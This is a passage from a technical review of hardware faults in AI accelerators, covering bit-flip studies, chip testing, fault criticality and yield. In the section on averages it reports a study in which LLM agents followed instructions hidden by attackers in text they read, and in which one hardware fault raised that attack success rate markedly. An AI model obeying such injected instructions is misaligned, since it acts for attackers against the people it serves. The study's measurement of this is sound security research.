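Researchers can reach different but correct conclusions about the same chip, depending on where they sample faults. Those who sample mostly weight registers and fraction bits will conclude that networks tolerate faults well, while those who sample running sums will find that a few faults can ruin a network's answers.

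The measured effect also depends on how the faulty PE is assumed to behave. Guerrero-Balaguera and colleagues note that many studies force a faulty MAC unit's result to zero. This is a mild fault, because the sum only loses a term. It is a fair model of a chip whose maker has found and bypassed the faulty unit, but an undetected stuck wire can add a huge number to the sum.

How long a fault lasts makes an even bigger difference. ResNet-50's 3.7 billion operations per picture come to about 56,000 for each PE of a 256 × 256 array, if software spreads the work evenly. A transient fault corrupts one of these operations, while a permanent fault can affect all 56,000, so even if it disturbs a high-order bit only once in 10,000 operations, it will do so several times per picture. Zhang and colleagues say that transient faults have little effect on overall accuracy even at high rates, which is consistent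 with their results for permanent faults.

### Language models under transient faults

Most work on faults in language models concerns transient faults. These models produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next, so one wrong token can change everything after it.

Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million transient faults, each flipping one or two bits. Performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% at worst. They warn that such scores overstate the models' robustness, because the quality of the text suffered noticeably.

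In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) injected single transient bit flips into three models on 13 tasks, and average accuracy fell by at most about five points. The loss depended heavily on which bit flipped. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, Microsoft's Phi model scored 84.00% without faults but 62.79% when the flip hit the highest exponent bit of a 16-bit number. A random flip would hit that bit one time in sixteen, so it would lower the average by 1.3 points. The measured average loss for faults in calculations while the model read the prompt was also 1.3 points, so this one bit position can account for practically all of it.

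Huang and colleagues found integer formats the most robust and bfloat16 the least, but Ait Alama and colleagues found bfloat16 more tolerant of some stuck-at faults than 32-bit floating point. The results may differ because of how each group chose the bits to corrupt. Bfloat16 and 32-bit floating point both have eight exponent bits, so a random flip hits the exponent half of the time in bfloat16 but a quarter of the time in the 32-bit format. Ait Alama and colleagues tested each bit position separately, which removes this effect.

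In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) injected transient faults into the instructions of a real GPU running six small language models. One flipped bit caused a crash or a wrong output in 21.7% of runs, and eight flipped bits did so in 85.6%. Most of these failures were crashes. Silent errors, in which the output was wrong but the run did not crash, came mainly from flips in the highest exponent bit. Flipping that bit changed the output in up to 24% of runs, compared with less than 1% for low-order bits, and in one run it turned a value of about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. About one in nine silent errors came from a wrong memory address, and software-level injection would have missed these.

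In *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) flipped random bits in the weights, again to model transient faults, and sorted the failed answers by type. With few flips, most were fluent but illogical. With more, the models mixed languages, stopped early or repeated meaningless tokens. This change was gradual for mathematics problems but abrupt for programming tasks, where all the failed answers were meaningless tokens once more than one bit in a billion had flipped.

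The results at the lowest error rates call for some caution. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so at an error rate of one in a trillion, only about one run in ten contains any flipped bit. Many of the illogical answers at that rate are probably the model's ordinary mistakes.

None of these experiments reproduces a permanently faulty PE. On a 256 × 256 array, each PE would handle about 107,000 of that model's 7 billion weights, and a stuck bit there could affect all of them for every token. The small average losses under transient faults are therefore no evidence that a language model would run well on a chip with a manufacturing defect.

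### Agents

An agent is a program in which a language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as sending a message or looking up a file, and then receives the result. Rubey, Coalson and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?*, compared more than 2,400 normal agent runs with more than 4,300 in which they had flipped two bits of one random weight. The fault lasts for the whole run, but it represents a memory error that error correction misses, not a permanent defect in the arithmetic circuits.

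In a test with several rounds of action, agents could see that a command had failed and try again. Depending on the model, they still completed the task in 3.3% to 25.9% of the runs where the fault had caused a badly formed command. They never recovered when the model repeated a single token until it reached its length limit.

Faults also increased output length by 38% on average, and runs with endless repetition accounted for 96% of the increase. Some of the remaining errors were hard to spot because the agent issued a valid command with a wrong number or the wrong recipient.

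### What a broken circuit really produces

Most of the language-model studies flip one or two random bits. Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, checked how well this matches the errors from a broken circuit. They simulated permanent stuck-at faults in the gates of a data-centre GPU, using a version with only two of its multiprocessors, and ran 63 small arithmetic programs on it. The work took more than 3 million simulator hours and produced about 600 million silently corrupted values:

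| Corrupted value | Share |
|---|---|
| Zero instead of the correct result | 50.7% |
| An ordinary but wrong number | 48.3% |
| Infinity or "not a number" | 1.0% |

Even among the ordinary wrong numbers, fewer than 40% differed from the correct value in only one bit, whereas Tung and colleagues cite reports of 72% to 98% for CPUs. Low-order bits flipped most often and exponent bits least, because the exponent circuits are simpler. The errors also formed regular patterns in memory, such as at every eighth or sixteenth address, because a GPU processes data in groups. A fault in the control logic often corrupted between 20% and 75% of a multiprocessor's output, while faults in the arithmetic units usually corrupted far less.

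A simple bit-flip model can both overstate and understate the effect of a fault. If it flips a random bit of a 32-bit floating-point number, it hits the exponent too often, a quarter of the time, and so exaggerates the typical error in a single value. But it changes only one value, while a real fault may change thousands in a regular pattern. Tung and colleagues recommend using measured distributions instead to choose first whether a value becomes zero or has flipped bits, then which bits flip and at which addresses the errors occur.

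Their own figures also have limits. The output memory initially held zeros, so a result the chip failed to write counted as a zero. In a running network, the same memory might hold an old result. The test programs were not neural networks, so the campaign measured error patterns rather than lost accuracy. A systolic array has much less control logic than a GPU and may produce fewer zeros.

The finding that high-order bits flip least often need not contradict the explanation that Zhang and colleagues gave for their speech recogniser. The two chips use different circuits, and a rare error can still determine the result if it is large enough and the fault is permanent.

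### Averages and individual chips

Researchers usually report the average accuracy over many random faults, but each customer receives one chip with one fault map. Suppose a maker promises that a network with 70% accuracy will lose no more than one percentage point on its chips. In one batch of 100 chips, every chip loses 1.4 points. In another, 98 chips lose nothing and two drop to zero accuracy. Both batches average 68.6%, but the maker can sell none of the first batch and 98 chips from the second, as long as it finds the two bad ones.

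Rubey and colleagues measured how often an agent followed instructions that attackers had hidden in the text it read. For one model, the attacks' success rate hardly changed when averaged over many random faults, going from 32.7% to 32.5%. The researchers then repeated the whole test with one fault that had caused an attack to succeed. With this fault, attacks succeeded 43% of the time instead of 31%, and in one group of tasks 92% instead of 57%. The agent completed its normal tasks as well as before, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect a fault.

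Small samples make the problem worse. Zhang and colleagues repeated each experiment with ten random placements of the faults, and Liu and colleagues used 50. If all 50 placements give good results, a researcher can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 6% of chips are bad. With ten placements, the limit is 26%. The reason for sorting faults by severity during testing is that a maker needs to know what share of chips falls below the promised accuracy, and which chips they are.

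## Testing the chip and deciding which faults matter

Factories begin by testing a chip's circuits directly, with patterns of 0s and 1s that reveal stuck-at faults. Running a neural network on the chip and checking its answers instead would not show which PE had caused an error, and could miss faults that another network might expose.

### Scan chains and test patterns

A tester can touch only the contacts on the surface of a die, not the wires inside a PE. Designers therefore give the chip a test mode that connects its one-bit registers in series to form long scan chains. The tester shifts a pattern into a chain one bit per clock cycle, lets the circuit compute normally for one cycle, then shifts out the result and compares it with the correct one.

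To reveal a stuck wire, a test pattern has to drive the wire to the opposite value and let the difference reach a register. An AND gate, for example, outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1. Setting both inputs to 1 reveals a 0 stuck on any of the gate's three wires, because each of these faults changes the output to 0. Inputs of 0 and 1 reveal a 1 stuck on the first input or on the output, and inputs of 1 and 0 reveal a 1 stuck on the second input. These three patterns cover all six stuck-at faults of the gate.

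For a whole circuit, engineers use automatic test pattern generation (ATPG), software that searches for a small set of patterns that reveals as many faults as possible. *InF-ATPG* (2025) cites an estimate that ATPG takes more than 20% of a chip's development time, often over a month, and uses reinforcement learning to speed it up. *DEFT* (2025) targets faults that are hard to detect, and replaces the search over 0s and 1s with a smooth optimisation problem, much like training a neural network.

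Some faults are not detected by any test pattern. Faiyazi Farkhad (2026), in *Testing and Validation of a Hardware Accelerator for Tensor Core Units*, examined six designs for a circuit that multiplies several pairs of numbers and adds the products. Some of the undetected faults were never triggered by a pattern, and the effects of the others never reached an output. A fault that no input can trigger is also harmless in use, but a fault may be harmful if the software just failed to find a pattern for it.

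Stuck-at patterns can also miss a slow wire. Makers therefore run further patterns at full speed, on the wafer and after packaging, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *AI Accelerator Testing Depends On DFT Innovations*, a 2026 report on current practice. *STRIVE* describes a test for slow MAC units in a systolic array, where a late signal can make a product that should be zero come out nonzero.

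### One set of patterns for thousands of PEs

According to the Duke University dissertation *Fault Modeling, Design-for-Test, and Fault Tolerance for Machine Learning Hardware*, running the pattern software on a whole array takes a lot of computing time and produces many patterns. The dissertation proposes generating a small set for one PE and reusing it for all the others. Sadi and Guin needed only 24 patterns for an 8-bit MAC unit. If each pattern has 32 bits (8 for the input, 8 for the weight and 16 for the incoming sum), the set has 768 bits. Sending a separate copy to each PE of a 256 × 256 array would take about 50 million bits.

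*A Review of Structural Testing Methods for ASIC based AI Accelerators* (Saeed, Tunio and colleagues, 2023) describes several ways to share test patterns. The AI chipmaker Graphcore generated patterns for one large block and reused them for all 304 copies on a chip with 24 billion transistors. Another method tests single processing elements (PEs), using the registers of neighbouring PEs to deliver patterns and capture results. Two neighbours cannot be tested at the same time, so the tester works through the array in four rounds, in a checkerboard arrangement.

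The chip can also check the results itself by comparing the outputs of identical PEs and treating the majority as correct. This works well for random defects, which affect few PEs. But if a systematic defect made most of the PEs fail in the same way, the comparison would flag the good ones.

Sending patterns to every PE at once reduces the amount of test data but makes many wires switch together. Faisal Goriawalla of Synopsys, a chip-design software company, told Semiconductor Engineering that test patterns can lower the supply voltage more than normal operation does. Good chips may then fail the test and be lost. Placing the test circuitry involves a similar compromise. According to Semiconductor Engineering's *Advanced DFT And Silicon Bring-Up For AI Chips*, a copy in every core takes up area, while a single set for the whole chip makes the wiring harder and keeps all the scan chains active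 at once. *A Scalable & Cost Efficient Next-Gen Scan Architecture* (Mangilal, Yilmaz and colleagues, 2024) discusses how NVIDIA handles test data by sending the patterns over a high-speed link.

### Built-in self-test

A chip can also generate its own test patterns. In a built-in self-test, a small circuit produces a stream of nearly random bits, and another compresses the chip's responses into a short number called a signature. The tester only has to supply a starting value and compare the signature with the correct one.

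Random patterns are poor at finding some faults. If a wire becomes 1 only when 16 particular inputs are all 1, a random pattern has one chance in 65,536 of revealing that the wire is stuck at 0. Saeed and colleagues report that Graphcore therefore used self-test for most faults and stored patterns for the rest. A faulty circuit can also produce the correct signature by accident, but the chance is only about one in 17 million with a 24-bit signature.

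### Locating the faulty PE

If each PE has its own scan chain, the chain with the wrong result identifies the faulty PE. Locating a fault from the array's outputs alone is harder because each output is a sum over a whole column.

Venkatasubramanian and colleagues get around this by choosing the inputs carefully. In the earlier 2 × 2 example, with inputs of 5 and 6, a stuck bit in one weight made the left column return 71 instead of 23, a difference of 48. A weight fault in the upper row would change the output by a multiple of 5, and one in the lower row by a multiple of 6. Since 48 is divisible by 6 but not by 5, the fault is in the lower row, and it changed the weight by 48/6 = 8. If both inputs had been 6, the difference could have come from either row.

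The inputs must have no common factors, but some errors are still ambiguous after one pass. If the input is 5 for the upper row and 6 for the lower row, an error of 6 in the upper row and an error of 5 in the lower row both give a difference of 30. A second pass with the inputs swapped identifies the faulty row, because the difference is then 36 for the upper row and 25 for the lower. With 16-bit numbers, a single pass fails to identify the row less than 1% of the time on a 256-row array. The range of 8-bit numbers contains only 31 primes, so an array of that size needs two passes. Each pass adds about one clock cycle and no hardware. The method works only for faults in weight registers, and only if each column has at most one faulty register.

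Liu (2023), in *Monitor Placement for Fault Localization in Deep Neural Network Accelerators*, adds hardware monitors instead. Each monitor sits inside a processing element (PE), compresses the partial sums into a signature and compares it with the correct one. If an error spreads to every PE below and to the right of the faulty one, as Liu assumes, monitors along the right and bottom edges are enough to locate any single faulty PE. The highest monitor on the right edge that reports an error gives the row, and the leftmost one on the bottom edge gives the column. This takes 2N − 1 monitors for an N × N array, which Liu proves is the minimum.

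A monitor takes up almost half as much area as a PE, but a large array needs relatively few:

| Array | Monitors | Added area | PEs that remain suspect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 511 | 0.36% | 1 |
| 256 × 256 | 255 | 0.18% | 4 |
| 32 × 32 | 63 | 2.86% | 1 |

The assumption about how errors spread is a serious limitation, because in a weight-stationary array the errors from most faults stay in one column. The monitors on the right edge would detect no error unless the fault was in the last column, and those at the bottom would identify the column but not the row. Liu's placement suits faults in the registers that pass inputs to the right.

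Once the tester has located the faulty PEs, Sadi and Guin store the fault map in a permanent memory on the die, which they call the fault status register, and run control wires from it to the PEs. Listing the faulty PEs of a 256 × 256 array takes 16 bits each, so four faulty PEs need 64 bits. Storing one bit for every PE takes 8 kilobytes, which is less than the list takes only if more than one PE in 16 is faulty.

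### Sorting faults by the output bits they can reach

The fault status register can also record how serious each fault is. Sadi and Guin's 2020 method divides faults into critical ones, which can cause large errors, and non-critical ones, which affect only the lowest bits of a MAC unit's output.

The first step is to decide how many low bits may be wrong. Sadi and Guin ran the image classifier AlexNet with errors in different numbers of low bits, and decided to tolerate errors in the lowest two bits for 8-bit arithmetic and the lowest four fraction bits for bfloat16.

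Next, software traces the circuit backwards from each output bit and lists every gate that can influence it, a set called the bit's logic cone. A gate is non-critical if it appears only in the cones of the low bits. In a circuit that multiplies two 2-bit numbers, a₁a₀ and b₁b₀, the lowest output bit is a₀ AND b₀, and the gate that computes it feeds nothing else. An XOR gate computes the next bit from a₁ AND b₀ and a₀ AND b₁, outputting 1 if exactly one of them is 1. The AND gates that produce these two inputs also determine the carry into the third bit, so a fault in either can do more damage. If errors are acceptable in the two lowest bits, only the first AND gate and this XOR gate are non-critical, out of eight gates in the multiplier.

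For the 8-bit MAC unit, Sadi and Guin put the worst error from non-critical faults at 1 + 2 + 4 = 7, where the 4 allows for a wrong carry into the third bit. A product of two 8-bit numbers can be as large as 16,384. However, their published algorithm removes the gates on this carry path from the critical list without adding them to the non-critical list. Anyone who followed it literally would leave those gates untested, although the reported counts do place every gate in one group or the other.

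The pattern software then produces a separate set of patterns for each group:

| MAC unit | Faults | Number of stuck-at faults | Share | Test patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | All | 878 | 100% | 24 |
| 8-bit | Critical | 854 | 97.3% | 23 |
| 8-bit | Non-critical | 24 | 2.7% | 4 |
| bfloat16 | All | 8,755 | 100% | 217 |
| bfloat16 | Critical | 7,552 | 86.3% | 195 |
| bfloat16 | Non-critical | 1,188 | 13.6% | 32 |

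The patterns detect every fault in the 8-bit unit and nearly 99% of those in the bfloat16 unit. Fifteen of the bfloat16 unit's faults are in neither group.

In the factory, the tester first sends the critical patterns to all PEs at once. The maker can permanently disable any PE that fails, or record the failure and let the customer decide. The PEs that pass then receive the non-critical patterns, and the fault status register records which PEs fail.

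Testing for critical faults first saves little time. It takes 23 patterns instead of 24 for the 8-bit unit, and a PE that goes through both rounds needs 27. But the maker learns which kind of fault each PE has and can bin the chip accordingly. Sadi and Guin suggest selling fault-free chips at a premium for uses such as self-driving cars, and chips with fewer than 5% faulty PEs for less demanding work.

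The customer's software supplies the highest rate of non-critical faults that its network can tolerate. If the chip exceeds that rate, its firmware switches off some of the faulty PEs and leaves the rest spread evenly across the columns. In a chip with independent PEs, speed falls in proportion to the number switched off. For systolic arrays, Sadi and Guin propose a software bypass that shifts the weights around the faulty PE, but this slows the chip more.

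### Accuracy with non-critical faults

Sadi and Guin tested three image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a standard set with 1,000 classes. They simulated a 128 × 128 array with 8-bit arithmetic and gave each faulty PE the worst error that a non-critical fault could cause. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images for which the right class is among the network's five best guesses. With 5% of the PEs faulty, it fell by less than 1% for AlexNet and ResNet-50, but the loss was larger for VGG-16. Top-1 accuracy, which counts only the best guess, fell by less than 1.5% for all three.

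Removing 30% of the convolution weights made the networks somewhat more sensitive to faults, and ResNet-50 lost 2.2% of its top-1 accuracy. Sadi and Guin did not retrain the networks after removing the weights, which would probably have helped. With 10% of the PEs faulty, the reduced version of AlexNet lost 3.2% of its top-5 accuracy. Switching off enough PEs to lower the fault rate to 5% in each column cut the loss to less than 1%.

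These small losses are compatible with the collapse that Zhang and colleagues saw with four faulty MAC units, because the faults in those units could change the high-order bits.

The simulation also placed the same number of faulty PEs in every column. At a rate of 5%, a column of 128 PEs has about six, so its sum can be off by at most about 45 in one pass through the array. If the 819 faulty PEs filled six columns instead, the sums in those columns could be off by 896. Real defects cluster, so the even spacing is reasonable only if the firmware can restore it by switching off PEs in the worst columns. Each result is an average over ten simulations, which is a poor guide to the worst chip. However, the limit on each error makes a disastrous result much less likely than with critical faults.

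### How much yield the method can save

The 5% in these results refers only to PEs with non-critical faults. The 8-bit unit has about 36 possible critical faults for every non-critical one. If random defects were equally likely to cause any of them, an array of 16,384 PEs with non-critical faults in 819 of them would also have about 29,000 critical faults. That is more than one per PE on average, so the chip would fail the first round of tests.

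A better measure of the benefit is the share of arrays that become usable. The 256 × 256 array on the imaginary 814 mm² die has an average of 0.2 faults in the mature process and one in the immature process. Tolerating a share t of the faults reduces the average number of harmful ones by a factor of 1 − t. The Poisson formula then gives the share of arrays that need no PEs switched off:

| Defects per cm² | No faults tolerated | 2.7% tolerated (8-bit) | 13.6% tolerated (bfloat16) |
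|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81.6% | 82.0% | 83.9% |
| 0.5 | 36.1% | 37.2% | 41.5% |

For 8-bit arithmetic, the gain is about half a percentage point in the mature process and one point in the immature one. For bfloat16, it is two to five points. These figures are rough because a fault's likelihood depends on the layout around it, and they cover only the array, not the rest of the die.

Most of the yield that Sadi and Guin hope to save must therefore come from switching off faulty PEs, which works whether or not the fault is critical. Tolerating a non-critical fault only keeps that one PE in use, which adds negligible speed in a chip with 65,536 independent PEs. The benefit is larger in a systolic array where removing one PE means giving up its whole column.

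### Harmless for which network?

Tracing gates is cautious because it labels any fault that could ever change a high bit as critical, even though many such faults may do no harm to a particular network. Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues looked for these harmless faults in *Functional Criticality Analysis of Structural Faults in AI Accelerators* by simulating a 128 × 128 array running LeNet, a small network that recognises handwritten digits.

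They began with faults on the multi-bit connections in and around a PE, which carry the input, the weight, the product and the incoming sum. More than 93% of these faults were benign, meaning accuracy stayed above a set threshold. The harmful ones were mostly in the exponent bits of the product and in the sign and exponent bits of the sum. But these results were enough to classify only 6% of the points inside a 32-bit PE, and 9.4% of those inside a 16-bit PE, as safe, because a gate deep inside the circuit usually feeds both harmless and harmful output bits. The same overlap makes Sadi and Guin's non-critical group so small.

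To find more benign faults, Chaudhuri and colleagues simulated faults in whole groups of gates. If a group's faults were benign, so were the faults in every gate that fed only that group. This method found that faults were benign at more than 60% of the points in the 32-bit adder and nearly 64% of those in the multiplier. If 60% of faults were tolerable on the imaginary die, the share of usable arrays would rise from 82% to 92% in the mature process and from 36% to 67% in the immature one.

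Those gains would apply only to that network. Chaudhuri and colleagues say the result depends on the network, the data and how software assigns work to PEs. The standard for "benign" was also fairly loose. The 32-bit version scored 99% without faults, and a fault counted as benign if accuracy stayed at 95% or more on 100 test images, so a "benign" fault could lower accuracy by four points, which a customer might well object to.

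Repeating the analysis for each customer's network would be slow, since simulating 100 points in the circuit took 58 hours with 45 parallel processes. Chaudhuri and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to predict which faults are critical, and a second to catch the first one's mistakes. Once they had extracted the circuit data, the predictions took about a tenth of a second per 100 points. In the 32-bit adder and multiplier, however, the two networks still labelled about 3% of the critical faults benign, even though these faults cut accuracy by more than 20%. A factory that didn't test for them could ship chips that fail badly.

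Sadi and Guin argue that a single analysis with ImageNet is enough for any other task, because networks trained on it adapt well to other kinds of pattern recognition. Their large tests covered only image classifiers, so the argument is weak for language models. Their method also lets the customer set the accuracy target, which is safer, but the same chip may then be acceptable for one network and not for another. The maker can guarantee the fault map and the size of the errors, but customers have to measure the effect on their own networks, and do so again whenever they change the network.

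## Switching off faulty columns and cores

A chip maker can switch off the part of the chip that contains the fault, so that customers don't have to prune or retrain their networks. The rest of the chip then gives correct results for any network, only more slowly. Zhang and colleagues call such remedies application-agnostic because they don't alter the network itself.

The loss depends mainly on the smallest part that the maker can switch off. On the imaginary 814 mm² die, a faulty PE takes up about 0.003 mm², but the maker may have to give up far more:

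| Part given up for one defect | Approximate area (mm²) |
|---|---|
| The whole die | 814 |
| One core of NVIDIA's H100 | 6 |
| One column of the 256 × 256 array | 0.8 |
| One core of Cerebras's wafer-sized chip | 0.05 |
| One PE of the 256 × 256 array | 0.003 |

### Treating a damaged grid as a smaller one

Engineers worked on this problem in the 1980s, when some of them hoped to build systolic arrays that covered a whole wafer. In *Fault-Tolerance and Two-Level Pipelining in VLSI Systolic Arrays*, Kung and Lam (1983) started with a single line of PEs. A faulty PE does no arithmetic, but its registers still pass the data on, so the data reaches the PEs after it one cycle late. The inputs and the partial sums are delayed by the same amount, so they still meet at the right moment. A line of n PEs with k faulty ones therefore gives the same results as a perfect line of n − k PEs, at the same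 rate.

Some earlier designs left many good cells unused. Others ran a wire past the faulty cells, but signals take longer to cross a long wire, so the whole array needed a slower clock.

To extend the method to grids, Kung and Lam proved what they call the cut theorem. If a line divides the array into two parts and every connection crossing it runs in the same direction, adding the same delay to all of those connections changes only the timing of the outputs. The part that sends data across the line receives nothing from the other, so it works as before. The other part receives the same data later, so it produces the same results later.

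One of their examples is a 4 × 4 grid in which data move right and down:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | good | good | **faulty** | good |
| Row 2 | good | **faulty** | good | good |
| Row 3 | **faulty** | good | good | good |
| Row 4 | **faulty** | good | good | good |

Each row has three good cells, and Kung and Lam joined all 12 into a complete 4 × 3 array. For instance, the cell in row 2, column 3 gets one stream of data from row 2, column 1, and the other from row 1, column 2. Both streams pass through the registers of a faulty cell. Removing whole rows and columns instead would leave at most six cells.

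The theorem doesn't apply if the faults lie on the diagonal from upper left to lower right, because the connections running right cross that line in one direction and those running down cross it in the other. Kung and Lam solved this by giving each cell an extra delay register. In a 10 × 10 grid with 28 faulty cells, the largest square array they could form was 6 × 6 without the extra registers and 7 × 7 with them.

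Kim and Reddy (1989), in *On the design of fault-tolerant two-dimensional systolic arrays for yield enhancement*, also used delay registers, along with a test that checks several PEs at once and an algorithm that rearranges the grid. They found that rearranging the grid did not reduce throughput.

These schemes need extra registers and switches in every PE, and Zhang and colleagues object to the complexity. Kung and Lam also assumed that registers and connections almost never fail, because they are much simpler than the cells. This assumption is less safe for a modern 8-bit PE. The multiplier and adder that Sadi and Guin analysed have about 200 gates, while the PE that Liu and colleagues simulated has 64 register bits, so a good share of the defects will probably hit the registers.

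### Dropping whole columns

A simpler method is to stop using every column that contains a faulty PE. In a weight-stationary array, software can ignore a bad column's output and assign its work to the other columns. If the fault is in a link that carries inputs to the right, the software has to stop using the row instead.

To estimate the loss, suppose k faults fall at random on an array with N columns. One fault misses a particular column with probability 1 − 1/N, and all k miss it with probability (1 − 1/N)^k. The expected number of columns with at least one fault is therefore

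N(1 − (1 − 1/N)^k)

For N = 256 the formula gives:

| Faulty PEs | Columns lost | Share of the array |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.4% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 1.6% |
| 10 | 9.8 | 3.8% |
| 100 | 83 | 32% |
| 655 (1% of PEs) | 236 | 92% |

When there are only a few faults, the array loses about one column per fault. With 100 faults, many share a column, but the array still loses nearly a third of its columns even though only 0.15% of its PEs are faulty. Clustering reduces the loss if it puts more of the faults in the same columns.

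Zhang and colleagues criticise this approach because it disables too much of the array at high defect rates. At the 1% rate common in research papers, only about 20 of the 256 columns would survive. On the imaginary die, however, random defects would rarely disable more than one or two columns.

An array's speed may not fall in proportion to the columns it loses, because software cuts each weight matrix into whole tiles. A layer with 2,000 outputs needs eight tiles across on a 256-column array and still needs eight with 250 columns. Losing six columns therefore doesn't slow this layer, but losing a seventh adds a ninth tile and about 12% more time. A layer with 4,096 outputs fits exactly into 16 tiles, so losing a single column adds a seventeenth tile and 6% more time, but the next 14 losses don't slow it further. Layers whose width is a multiple of 256 use every column of a perfect array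 in every tile, so they slow down as soon as the array loses one.

The loss is much greater if a faulty column cannot pass data on to the next one. Liu and colleagues use an array in which weights move from column to column, starting at the left. When there are more faults than the chip can repair, they discard the columns with unrepaired faults and any columns cut off from the on-chip memory. They considered keeping rows of different lengths, but this would make memory access irregular and slow.

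If data cannot pass through faulty columns, only the columns to the left of the first fault remain usable. The k faults divide an array of N columns into k + 1 stretches of equal average length, so about N/(k + 1) columns remain. With four faults in 256 columns, about 51 columns remain, compared with 252 if data can pass through the faulty ones. Liu and colleagues therefore repair the leftmost faults first.

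### Bypassing a faulty PE in software

Sadi and Guin propose a way to bypass faulty processing elements in a systolic array without changing the hardware. The software inserts a line of zeros into the weight matrix at the position of the faulty element, then shifts the remaining weights by one place and the inputs to match. The network keeps all its weights, but the array spends some of its time multiplying zeros.

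Bypassing faulty processing elements (PEs) adds an estimated N × F × T multiply-accumulate operations, where N is the number of PEs along one side of the array, F is the number of columns with at least one PE to bypass, and T is the number of tiles. AlexNet's largest weight matrix has 4,096 × 9,216 weights, so it needs 576 tiles on a 256 × 256 array. Four faulty columns then add 256 × 4 × 576 = 589,824 operations for each input, or 1.6% of the matrix's 37.7 million.

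This is the same share as the array loses by dropping four columns, so the method saves hardware but does not avoid the loss of speed. The formula also ignores that the array processes a matrix in whole tiles, which can raise the loss to 6% for a matrix with 4,096 outputs. A chip with independent PEs would lose only four PEs out of 65,536, or 0.006% of its speed.

Zeros neutralise only some faults. If a stuck bit changes a weight of 0 to 8, the result is still correct as long as the input is also 0. But partial sums from the PEs above pass through the faulty PE, and a stuck bit in its adder will corrupt them. In that case the software has to fill the whole column with zeros and ignore its output.

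### Disabling whole cores

Many chips divide their work among cores, each with its own arithmetic circuits, registers and control logic. Because the cores work independently, the maker can disable one without affecting the data that the others receive. In an early example given by Cerebras, Intel sold a two-core processor called the Core Duo in 2006 and sold the chips with one bad core as the Core Solo.

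Chipmakers can switch off faulty cores and sort chips by how many still work, which is a form of binning. AMD and Intel usually sell a top model with every core active and cheaper models with some disabled. NVIDIA's data-centre GPUs are so large that even the top model has disabled cores. The H100 has 144 cores, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors, but is sold with 132 active, so a die can have up to 12 faulty cores and still qualify.

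If a chip has n cores and each works with probability p, independently of the others, the probability that at least m of them work is

P = Σ C(n, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(n−i), summed from i = m to n

C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i cores out of n. For a core of area s, the Poisson formula gives p = exp(−sD). If the H100's 144 cores filled its whole die, each would take up 5.65 mm², and the share of dies with enough working cores would be:

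| Cores that must work | 0.1 defects per cm² | 0.5 defects per cm² |
|---|---|---|
| 144 | 44% | 1.7% |
| 142 | 95% | 23% |
| 140 | 99.9% | 63% |
| 136 | over 99.9% | 98% |
| 132 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

In the immature process, a maker that sold only perfect chips would discard 98% of its output. If it required only 132 working cores, it could sell nearly every chip. Or it could sell the best 63% as a 140-core model and most of the rest as a 132-core model.

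Clustering weakens this result a little. With a clustering parameter of 2, about 3% of dies in the immature process would have more than 12 defects, compared with about 0.02% when defects are spread evenly.

The parts of the die that the maker cannot switch off are a bigger problem. Cerebras estimates that caches, memory controllers and on-chip wiring may take up as much as half of a chip. Designers can protect these parts in other ways, but any unprotected area follows the ordinary yield formula. If 10% of the 814 mm² die had no protection, the immature process would lose a third of dies to defects in that area, however many spare cores they had.

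NVIDIA says that Rubin, its newest GPU design (2026), has 224 cores on two dies, but it doesn't say how many it builds. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Packs 336 Billion Transistors* reports that the cores are arranged in eight clusters, and that the published diagram shows some clusters with 30 cores and others with 26. Four of each would make 224. If all eight clusters are built with at least 30 cores, NVIDIA builds 240 or more and activates at most 93% of them, compared with 92% on the H100. However, the clusters could differ by design.

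### Cores small enough for a whole wafer

A chip with smaller cores loses less silicon to each defect. Cerebras took this idea to an extreme with its Wafer Scale Engine 3, a square of 46,225 mm² that holds 970,000 cores. The company published a comparison between this chip and a wafer of H100-sized GPUs, assuming 0.1 defects per cm² for both:

| | 72 GPU dies | One wafer-sized chip |
|---|---|---|
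| Total area | 58,608 mm² | 46,225 mm² |
| Expected defects | 59 | 46 |
| Area lost per defect | 6.2 mm² | 0.05 mm² |
| Total area lost | 361 mm² | 2.2 mm² |

Cerebras, which makes the wafer-sized chip, concludes that the GPUs lose 164 times as much silicon. Its comparison is slightly uneven. Cerebras divides the H100's area by its 132 active cores to get 6.2 mm² per core, but divides the wafer-sized chip's area by all its cores, active or not, to get 0.05 mm². The GPU dies also have a larger total area, so they have more defects. If all cores are counted on both chips, the GPU loses about 119 times as much area per defect.

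The GPUs lose only 0.6% of their silicon to defects, and the wafer-sized Cerebras chip only 0.005%. The products sold differ much less in their share of disabled cores, which is 8.3% for the H100 and 7.2% for the Cerebras chip.

One large square chip also wastes more of a round wafer than many small ones. A wafer of GPUs provides more active silicon than a Cerebras wafer if at least about 80% of the GPU dies are good enough to sell. The main reason to build a wafer-sized chip is faster communication. According to *TEMP* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025), links between neighbouring parts of a wafer have six times the bandwidth and a fifth of the delay of links between GPUs on circuit boards.

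### Why 70,000 cores are inactive

The inactive cores amount to about 1,500 for every expected defect, and Cerebras has not explained the number.

Part of the answer may be the way the chip repairs itself. Redundant wiring routes data around a bad core and connects a nearby spare. Wang, Wei and colleagues say that Cerebras uses the redundant cores to keep the grid regular, so that software never has to deal with gaps. This requires spare cores near every place where a defect might land, and most of them will never replace a bad core.

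But this can hardly account for all 70,000 cores. If the cores formed a square grid, it would have about 985 on each side. Even if each of the chip's 46 defects disabled a full column, the chip would lose only about 45,000 cores.

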